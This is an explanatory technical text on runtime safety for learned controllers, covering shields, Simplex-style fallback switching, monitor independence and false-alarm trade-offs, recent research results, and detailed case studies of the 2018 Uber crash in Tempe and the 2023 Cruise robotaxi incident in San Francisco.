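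Deleting an action is harder when the choice is a steering angle or a motor force, because there are infinitely many possible values. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) defines a set of safe actions for each state. An action is safe if it breaks no limit now and leaves the system in a state from which it can recover, whatever disturbances occur within an assumed range.

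They consider three ways to draw a random action from this set. The first keeps drawing until an action is safe, but each check requires solving an optimisation problem. The second gives a higher probability to actions that better serve the controller's goal and zero probability to unsafe ones, but a single draw usually requires solving many such problems. The third, which they prefer, adds a random term to the controller's goal and then solves for the best action that respects the limits. This requires solving only one problem and always gives a safe action. Many of these actions would lie exactly on the boundary of the safe set, so they add a penalty that keeps actions slightly inside it.

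The guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed range. Gros and Zanon make the range wide enough to cover every error their model has made so far, and let the controller learn only in ways that keep those errors covered. They tested this in simulation on a system with two variables, starting from a slightly wrong model. The controller improved without endangering the system, even when the system was unstable. With a finite amount of data, though, the next error may be larger than any before it, so they accept that the probability of staying safe is below 100%, but don't calculate how far below.

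The shield also depends on the controller identifying its state correctly. Suppose the walker is on the edge, but 5% of the time, independently at each step, its sensors place it one row higher. The shield then allows "down", because "down" is safe from that row. If the policy's best-rated move there is "right", the walker steps off only when it also draws "down" at random, and the risk over ten squares is about 1.2%. But a policy trained to follow the edge may rate "down" best in that row, since that leads back to its usual path. The risk is then about 38%, higher than the 22% from random actions without a shield. Removing the random actions while keeping the shield raises the risk to 40%.

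A more cautious shield would block every move that is unsafe in any square the walker might be in. That would prevent these falls, but the walker has to move down at the end to reach the goal. If it can't tell whether it is above the goal or above the last square of the cliff, the shield will block "down", and the walker will never reach the goal unless it gets a better observation of its position or another controller takes over.

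## Controllers that switch to a safer controller

A walker that can't tell whether the goal or the cliff is below it needs another controller to take over. Many engineers include one from the start, using a capable policy for normal operation and a simple, trusted controller as its fallback. A monitor checks the system's state, the policy's proposed actions, or both, and a switching rule determines which controller drives the motors. The fallback only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it can be simple enough to verify. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't have to match the capable policy.

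Lui Sha and others developed this design, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It was originally meant for testing new controllers on dangerous machinery, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they haven't. The system runs the fast program and checks that the output is sorted. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the data instead, so the result is correct whatever faults the fast program has.

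A steering command often cannot be checked for correctness the way a sorted list can. Sha therefore uses a weaker rule, which rejects any command that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can stabilise it, and allows all others. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose complex main flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older and simpler 747 design, can handle.

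Like the shield on the cliff walk, a monitor that checks each command can block a bad random action, but it can make the wrong decision if it misjudges the state.

### Switching while there is still time

The system has to switch while the fallback controller can still keep it safe. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second and its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and the brakes take half a second to respond, the vehicle travels another 10 metres first, so the monitor has to act while an obstacle is still at least 50 metres away. If the monitor can detect obstacles reliably only within 25 metres, the vehicle should not go faster than about 13.5 metres per second.

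Nesti and colleagues describe several ways to find the boundary. For a simple machine, engineers can calculate a region of attraction, the set of states from which the simple controller is certain to bring the machine back to balance. The team used this method for a pole that a rotating arm keeps upright. The standard calculation gives a region inside the true one, so its errors are on the safe side. Reachability analysis finds every state the system might reach from its current one, but can require more computing power than a small machine has. For a wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner, the team set limits on speed and distance from obstacles.

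The system also needs a rule for returning to the capable policy. If the safer controller starts braking when an obstacle is 50 metres away and hands back control at 51 metres, the vehicle may switch back and forth between the two. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. A common solution is to make the condition for returning to the capable policy stricter than the condition for leaving it.

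A cautious boundary limits what the capable policy can do. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this limitation for path-following mobile robots. Their system has several safe controllers instead of one and calculates the boundary during operation to suit the current situation. It remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

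### How many alarms are real

Suppose a policy misrecognises its situation once in 10,000 decisions, and the monitor catches 90% of these errors but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other decisions. In a million decisions, the policy makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 90 of them. The monitor also raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real.

Switching at every alarm may still be worthwhile. The system uses its fallback 10,089 times to prevent 90 errors, or about 112 times per error, so this is justified only if an uncaught error is more than about 112 times as bad as a needless fallback. Hitting a person is far worse than 112 needless stops, but dropping a parcel may not be worse than that many.

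The break-even point depends heavily on the monitor:

| Monitor | Errors caught per million decisions | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 10,089 | 0.9% | 112 |
| Catches every error | 100 | 10,099 | 1.0% | 101 |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 90 | 1,090 | 8% | 12 |
| Shares half of the policy's mistakes | 45 | 10,044 | 0.4% | 223 |
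| Two independent monitors must agree | 81 | 181 | 45% | 2.2 |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few errors. It also matters for everyday use, because with the original monitor a taxi making one decision per second would stop needlessly every 100 seconds on average.

Requiring two monitors to agree gives the best ratio, but only if their errors are independent. Running the same monitor twice can repeat the same error, as with the forklift's second look. The state may also become unrecoverable while the controller waits for a second reading.

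The table assumes that the fallback always works and never does harm. If it prevented harm after only half of the real alarms, the break-even ratio would double to 224. If it caused an accident as bad as an uncaught error after 0.9% of the false alarms, it would cause 90 accidents, as many as the monitor prevents.

### The two conditions

Every safety guarantee of this kind depends on two conditions:

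- **Independent monitor:** the monitor must not share the policy's mistake.
- **Safe takeover:** the fallback must be safe in the state the system is really in, which may not be the state that the monitor reports.

Switching to a safer controller helps only if the monitor detects the problem and the fallback is right for the situation. A monitor with the same blind spot as the policy raises no alarm. Braking, a common fallback, is usually safe when there is an obstacle ahead, but not when the vehicle is on a railway crossing. Both conditions also apply when the fallback is a human operator, as in the Uber test car in Tempe in 2018. A fallback can also cause harm itself, as it did with the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023.

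### Teaching a fallback to take over halfway

Engineers usually design the fallback by hand, but a machine can also learn one. *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned fallback for a simulated car turning left across oncoming traffic. The main policy learned to speed up and pass in front of the first oncoming car. A second policy, trained on the same task but penalised for driving at similar speeds to the first, learned to slow down and pass between the oncoming cars. To simulate a less certain sensor, the researchers then enlarged the collision zone around the first oncoming car by 50%. The fast policy crashed, but the slower route stayed safe.

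Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022), in *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, added a switch, which that experiment lacked. Their controller simulates both policies against the kinds of driver that fit its observations so far, and uses the policy that crashes less often. Both policies were trained only with aggressive drivers, who don't slow down for the car. The tests used 200 mixtures of aggressive and cooperative drivers.

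A fallback trained only from the start of the turn may perform badly if it takes over halfway through at high speed, so half of the fallback's training runs started from states that the fast policy had reached.

| Controller | Success without takeover training | Success with takeover training |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 49.6% | – |
| Fallback alone | 88.5% | 95.4% |
| Switching between the two | 89.0% | 100% |

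This directly tests safe takeover, because only the fallback's training changed. Switching was barely better than using the fallback all the time when the fallback lacked that training. With the training, the car was also nearly as fast as under the fast policy, averaging about 12.4 time steps per successful turn, compared with 12.0 for the fast policy and 14.7 for the fallback alone.

The 100% result is weaker evidence about independence, because the tests used the same two kinds of driver that the controller's simulations included. Lecerf and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction of other drivers is simple and that detecting their behaviour better would make the system more robust.

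### A wrapper that switches on estimated value

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, add a switch to a learned policy without retraining it. The switch uses a critic, an estimate of the total future reward from each state that the system learns along with the policy. At each step:

1. The wrapper compares the critic's value for the current state with the best value so far.
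2. If the new value is higher by at least a small fixed amount, the wrapper records it and uses the learned policy.
3. Otherwise it makes a random draw, which selects the learned policy with a probability that shrinks over time and the fallback in all other cases.

If the fallback reaches the goal from any starting state with a certain probability, the wrapped policy is guaranteed to do so with at least that probability. If the critic's values have an upper limit, they can improve by the fixed amount only finitely many times. The random draws also select the learned policy only finitely many times, because the probability of selecting it shrinks fast enough. The fallback therefore eventually takes control permanently.

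The critic learns alongside the policy and may well share its mistakes, but this proof holds even if the critic is wrong, as long as its values are bounded. The guarantee depends on the fallback, which must work from any state the learned policy may have led the system into. The proof also shows only that the system eventually reaches the goal, so something could still break on the way. A second theorem limits how far the system can stray, under stronger assumptions about the critic and the fallback.

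Bolychev and colleagues tested the wrapper on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. They used learned policies from early, middle and late in training and ran 30 trials of each combination. The most cautious mode, in which the random draw never selects the learned policy, reached the goal every time and earned more reward than the fallback alone. The boldest mode, which starts with a 95% chance of using the learned policy in step 3, earned about as much reward as that policy but sometimes failed to reach the goal with policies from early or middle training.

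They attribute the misses to test runs that were too short for the guarantee to take effect, and the numbers support this. The chance in step 3 shrinks by only 0.01% per step. After 1,000 steps, the length of the longest runs, the boldest mode would still choose the learned policy 86% of the time, so the fallback had almost no chance to take over permanently.

The cautious mode gives some evidence that the fallback can take over safely, since it still reached the goal after badly trained policies had been in control. But 30 successes in 30 trials only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%. Both tasks give the controllers an accurate reading of the state, so the tests don't cover misrecognition.

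### A shield that switches on estimated risk

A critic can also estimate danger instead of reward. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to predict the future safety cost of taking a given action in a given state. If the predicted cost of the policy's proposed action is above a threshold, a shield replaces that action with one from a second, safer policy.

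The safer policy is trained to behave as differently as possible from an adversary that has first been trained to look for danger. This is an indirect way to get safe behaviour, because a policy can differ greatly from the adversary and still run into a danger the adversary never found.

The shield was tested on two simulated navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, in which the machine has to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. The search for violations started from risky states, steered towards unfamiliar ones, and was limited to 100 runs. The shield reduced the number of violations found from 94 to 63 in Maze and from 86 to 57 in Navigation2, so about two thirds remained.

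Le and colleagues also used a model checker, a program that tests whether a simplified map of the policy's behaviour satisfies a safety rule. It found violations in both tasks before they added the shield and none afterwards, but the search still found violations. An engineer who relied on the model checker alone would have approved both shielded policies. They conclude that the search is a necessary second check.

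The search counts a violation when the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold, and the same critic triggers the shield. If the critic rates a dangerous state as safe, the shield doesn't act and the search doesn't count a violation. The experiment therefore can't show whether the monitor is independent of the errors it is supposed to catch. It also doesn't test safe takeover separately, because a remaining violation could come from a failure to switch or a failure of the safer policy.

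Le and colleagues also studied a simulated insulin-dosing task but left it out of the shield test. Harm in that task builds up and appears only after a delay, which makes a shield difficult to train. A dose can't be taken back, so a monitor that waits for low blood sugar may act too late for an easy recovery.

### DEPLOY-RL: deploy, abstain or refuse

Engineers can also decide in advance whether a policy should run at all. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, do this for factory controllers. The operator first writes a "deployment contract", which describes the conditions the policy will face, the highest acceptable failure probability (5% by default) and the fallback controller. The method then works as follows:

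1. It tests the policy in simulation, concentrating on likely conditions near the border between success and failure.
2. A neural network uses the results to predict the policy's failure probability under the contract.
3. The method adds a safety margin, which it calculates from 500 other policies whose results are known from separate simulations.
4. If the prediction plus the margin is at most 5%, it deploys the policy. If the prediction alone is above 5%, it refuses. In between, it abstains and the fallback runs the plant.

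With a margin of two percentage points, for example, it would deploy a policy with a predicted failure probability of 2%, abstain at 4% and refuse at 8%.

The method scores each simulated run on how often the policy broke the limits, how bad the worst cases were and how long it took to recover. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure, so a run can fail without an accident. A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's conditions.

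To set the margin, the method scores each of the 500 policies. A safe policy scores zero, and an unsafe policy's score is higher if its predicted failure probability was lower. The margin is the 451st smallest score, so a new policy from the same pool has at most a 10% chance of scoring above it. Any unsafe policy that the method deploys must have scored above the margin, so the chance that a new policy is both unsafe and deployed is also at most 10%.

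This guarantee limits the share of all candidate policies that are both unsafe and deployed, so the share of deployed policies that are unsafe can be higher. If fewer than 10% of the candidates were unsafe, deploying every candidate would satisfy the guarantee. If the method deployed only half of the candidates, up to a fifth of those deployed could be unsafe.

The measured results were better than the bound. Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the 14 other methods. The method reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies. Without the option to abstain, 16.4% of deployed policies were unsafe.

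The method evaluates a policy by its simulated results rather than the policy's own ratings, so it is more independent of the policy than a critic trained alongside it. But if the simulator models the plant incorrectly, the same error can affect both the policy trained in it and the test used to approve that policy. Jang and colleagues tested part of this problem by changing the operating conditions. When these differed from the contract by 10%, the unsafe share rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it rose to 19.4%, nearly twice the promised limit. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

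The fallback is a standard industrial controller that plans ahead with a model of the plant, with its safety limits tightened by 15%. In the same comparison, a controller of this type had a failure figure of 11.2%, and a simpler industrial controller had 22.3%. Abstaining could therefore replace a doubtful policy with a controller that is no safer. The tightened version may do better, but the results don't include a separate failure rate for the cases where it takes over.

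### Giving the monitor its own detector

A monitor can easily be less independent of the policy than it looks. The monitor in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Selby and Staley, 2022) switches off a game-playing policy when the screen looks unfamiliar. It uses the policy's own feature extractor, the part of the network that reduces an image to the numbers the policy works with. If the extractor discards an important detail, neither the policy nor the monitor can respond to it. Selby and Staley trained the policy on the game Breakout with a black background and then made the background grey. In one example, the monitor took 50 time steps to detect a slightly grey background, a delay that could be fatal in a car.

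*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate obstacle detector for a simulated car. The detector has no learned parts and works from the geometry of laser scans. Engineers can calculate the distance within which it is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height, and from that, the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

One experiment simulated misrecognition by recording the learned policy's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle in the way. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the monitor and in none of the ten with it. This experiment tests independence more directly than the wrapper or shield experiments do, because the monitor had to find an obstacle that the policy had missed.

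The basic monitor also braked for obstacles in the next lane, which the car would not have hit, so the car finished only one of ten runs past such an obstacle. When Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are, the car finished seven of ten. They proved that the monitor keeps its original guarantee when it uses a learned output, as long as that output and the learned obstacle detector don't depend on each other. The monitor must not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because a single fault could then disable both detectors.

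The monitor is only partly independent of the learned policy because both use laser scans, and the guarantee assumes that the sensors work. If the lane estimate and the learned obstacle detector fail together, the car can be less safe than with the basic monitor. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away from the car, so it doesn't apply to a pedestrian crossing the road.

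## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian who was never recognised

An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

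The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system reported no fault during the trip, and the car was on a mapped route, in dry weather and within its speed limit, so neither of SAE International's conditions for a fallback was met. The system misrecognised what was in front of it, and nothing in the NTSB's account involves a random draw.

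### The last 5.6 seconds

The system detected Herzberg with radar and then with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It gave each object a label (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other") and predicted a path for it. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
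| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
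| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the system predicted for the pedestrian stayed clear of the car. The system then planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked. The system recognised an emergency because of where she already was, having never predicted that she would cross.

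The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### Why the system did not predict that she would cross

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

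The system tracked Herzberg until the crash, but whenever its label for her changed, it stopped using her tracking history. Several positions in a row, each a few feet further from the kerb, would have shown that she was crossing the road. After each change the system had only one position to use, so she seemed to be standing still.

The lost history probably explains only part of the failure. The system classified her as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. Judging by the lane widths and her average pace, she walked about 6 feet across the road in that time, yet the system still expected her to continue along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal that came with the label than to the movement its sensors had recorded, although the NTSB notes that the prediction also depended on other factors.

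Even if the system had labelled the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted the crossing, because it gave pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian. Uber did prepare its operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

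Such systems often change an object's label. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure*, a 2025 study of roadside lidar sensors, describes a classifier that switched between several classes as its estimate of an object's size grew. It still labelled 47 of 48 objects correctly for most of the time it tracked them. The study suggests steadying the label by choosing the most probable class over the object's whole history. In Tempe this might have preserved the tracking history, but it could not have produced the right label, because "pedestrian" was never one of the candidates.

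A monitor could also treat a changing label as a warning. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) turns this idea into a rule that software can check: an object must keep its class once it has one. In the study's example data, one object breaks the rule by changing from cyclist to pedestrian. Herzberg's lidar labels broke it at least 2.7 seconds before impact, when there was still time to stop. The monitor could have detected this without determining which label was right, but it would raise many false alarms if harmless objects change labels often.

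### One second without braking

Uber's system defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or building up the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The first limit is about 70% of the braking the car was capable of on a good surface. In an emergency, the system did the following:

1. It held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator.
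2. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

These rules worked badly together. If an obstacle stays in the way, waiting a second increases the braking needed to avoid it. A situation that already required more than the limits allowed would therefore end in step 3, unless the obstacle moved or the system found a way round it. In practice, the design left most such real emergencies to the operator, and in Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

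Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. According to press reports collected by Macrae (2022) in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, frequent braking and swerving was a real problem and had given one operator mild concussion in late 2017. The reports also describe a commercial motive, a new target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but found that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk.

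### What earlier braking could have done

A simplified calculation of the delay's effect assumes that the car was travelling at a steady 43 mph (19.2 metres per second) and could brake at the full 7 metres per second squared immediately.

Braking at 7 metres per second squared from 19.2 metres per second, the car needed 19.2² / (2 × 7), or about 26 metres, to stop. Without braking, it would have covered that distance in about 1.4 seconds, so a full stop required at least that much warning. If it had started braking with 1.2 seconds left, when it was about 23 metres away, it would have hit her at √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) = 6.8 metres per second, or about 15 mph.

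In reality, the system also limited how quickly the braking could build up. At 5 metres per second cubed, it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than the time left. The same calculation with that limit gives a very different result:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 15 mph |
| Braking builds up at 20 m/s³, Uber's later limit | 22 mph |
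| Braking builds up at 5 m/s³, the limit at the time | 34 mph |
| What happened | 39 mph (recorded) |

Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have reduced the impact speed by only about 5 mph. To get most of the benefit, Uber also had to let the car brake more abruptly.

Braking can prevent a collision without stopping the car, if it gives the person time to get out of the way. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car. At her average pace, that would have taken about 0.4 seconds. Immediate full braking would have delayed the car by slightly more than that, so the 15 mph impact might not have happened. If the system had predicted her path 3.9 seconds before impact, it could have avoided her by slowing at less than 1 metre per second squared, which a passenger would hardly have noticed.

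### Why the human fallback failed

Vasquez was looking down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to WSIU (2023), a US public broadcaster, her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program used by Uber employees. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

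An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough, although she appears on the dashboard video only about 2 seconds before impact. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg ahead in the next lane. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding.

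That is different from taking over during the one second of action suppression. Earlier in the trip, the system had sounded an alert because it was switching itself off, and Vasquez had taken control 3 seconds later. A 3-second response to an alert at the start of the suppression would have come well after the impact. The fallback could work only if the operator was already watching the road and noticed the danger before the system detected it.

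The NTSB describes research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, a problem it calls automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the final trip she spent 34% of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Her eyes were independent of the car's sensors, but her attention probably depended on how well the system usually drove, so she was not a fully independent monitor.

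Uber had also reduced the support for its operators by going from two people per car to one about five months before the crash, which allowed it to run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so the company had evidence that its operators were an unreliable fallback.

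The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking was another fallback and could detect pedestrians with its own radar and camera. Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

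### The causes, in the NTSB's order

The NTSB listed the causes as follows:

1. **Probable cause:** Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.
2. **Contributing causes at Uber:** first, inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks; second, ineffective oversight of operators; and third, a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.
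3. **Further contributing factors:** first, Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and second, the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

This list does not name the misrecognition. The NTSB expected experimental software to make mistakes, and mainly asked whether Uber had protected the public from them. This makes sense for a test programme, where better safeguards can prevent harm from errors that nobody has found yet, but it leaves part of the technical failure unexplained. *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management* (Appicharla, 2025) criticises the NTSB for not establishing why the labels kept changing or whether the training data lacked relevant examples. Without that information, outsiders can't estimate how often the same software would have misrecognised another person pushing a bicycle.

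Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for the crash. They charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes:

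- **Prediction:** the system kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- **Braking:** Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 metres per second cubed.
- **Fallbacks:** Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on. Uber put two people in each car again, and added a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

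Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber's results, included in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which Uber concluded would have prevented the crash.

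The rerun does not show which change improved the result. The new version included other changes not listed here, and it labelled Herzberg correctly early on. The rerun therefore didn't test whether keeping the tracking history would have saved her if the labels had continued to change. A better test would give the new software the original sequence of wrong labels and check whether it still predicted the crossing.

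Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop within about 9 metres. At the 45 mph allowed in Tempe, it needs about 29 metres, so the system would have to start braking while objects were much further away and harder to identify.

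## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: a safe manoeuvre in the wrong situation

Five years after Uber's car in Tempe braked too late, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped within two seconds. It then drove on with her trapped underneath in order to pull over to the side of the road, which is a routine safety manoeuvre.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise. Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted version with a California regulator, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline and adds a safety engineer's criticism.

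### Two impacts and a restart

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. About two seconds after the light changed, with both cars already moving, a woman began to cross the road ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

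| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the taxi's lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The taxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi hits her |
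| 0.23 | – | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | – | It detects a wheel problem and begins to stop again |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

Between the two stops, the taxi dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph. She suffered serious injuries but survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The Nissan's driver fled.

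The taxi could have avoided hitting her only if it had commanded its brakes the moment she landed in its lane. It did so about half a second later. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

Exponent's figures leave 2.1 seconds between the Nissan hitting the woman and the last moment when the taxi could have braked in time, which suggests that the taxi could have avoided hitting her if it had reacted to the first collision. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even then. The taxi predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but its software checked only whether either would cross the taxi's path.

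Koopman examines the taxi's earlier acceleration. The taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would have left the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to respond when something else went wrong. Koopman also considers the acceleration inconsistent with a California rule that drivers should slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

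### What the taxi got wrong after the impact

The taxi's collision detector correctly registered an impact. It used the object-tracking data from just before contact to work out which part of the car had hit the woman. At that moment the lidar sensors detected little of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data placed her beside the taxi when she was in front of it, so the software recorded a side impact.

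A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car misclassified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. Exponent identified this misclassification as the root cause of the second movement.

The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so staying where it was should have completed the manoeuvre. But its onboard map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software classified the taxi as not yet in an acceptable place to stop. The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

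The software also failed to recognise that someone was under the car. The woman's feet and lower legs stayed in view of a camera on the left side from the impact until the final stop. The system briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

The label Cruise's software gave the pedestrian made no difference to the pullover, whereas in Tempe the changing label had been a large part of the problem. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a person, even if it had no label. A system better at telling pedestrians from other small objects would therefore still have pulled over, unless it also located her correctly.

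In a blog post about the findings, Cruise called the map error a contributing factor, not a leading cause. On this street, correcting either error would probably have kept the taxi still. If it had located the impact correctly, it would have made an emergency stop, and if its map had been right, it would presumably have accepted its position. Cruise's ranking makes more sense for the fleet as a whole, because a misread impact can set a car moving from any lane, and a correct map prevents this only when the car is already in the outermost one.

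The final stop also resulted from a misreading. The woman trapped beneath the car caused one wheel to turn at a different speed from the others. According to Luu's published notes on the law firm's report, the system mistook this for a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car. It could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, looking for a place to pull over.

This time the wrong diagnosis led to the right action, which was to stop, but three seconds passed between the fault and the final stop. If the taxi had braked at the same average rate as it had after the impact, it could have stopped from 7.7 mph in about 0.8 seconds.

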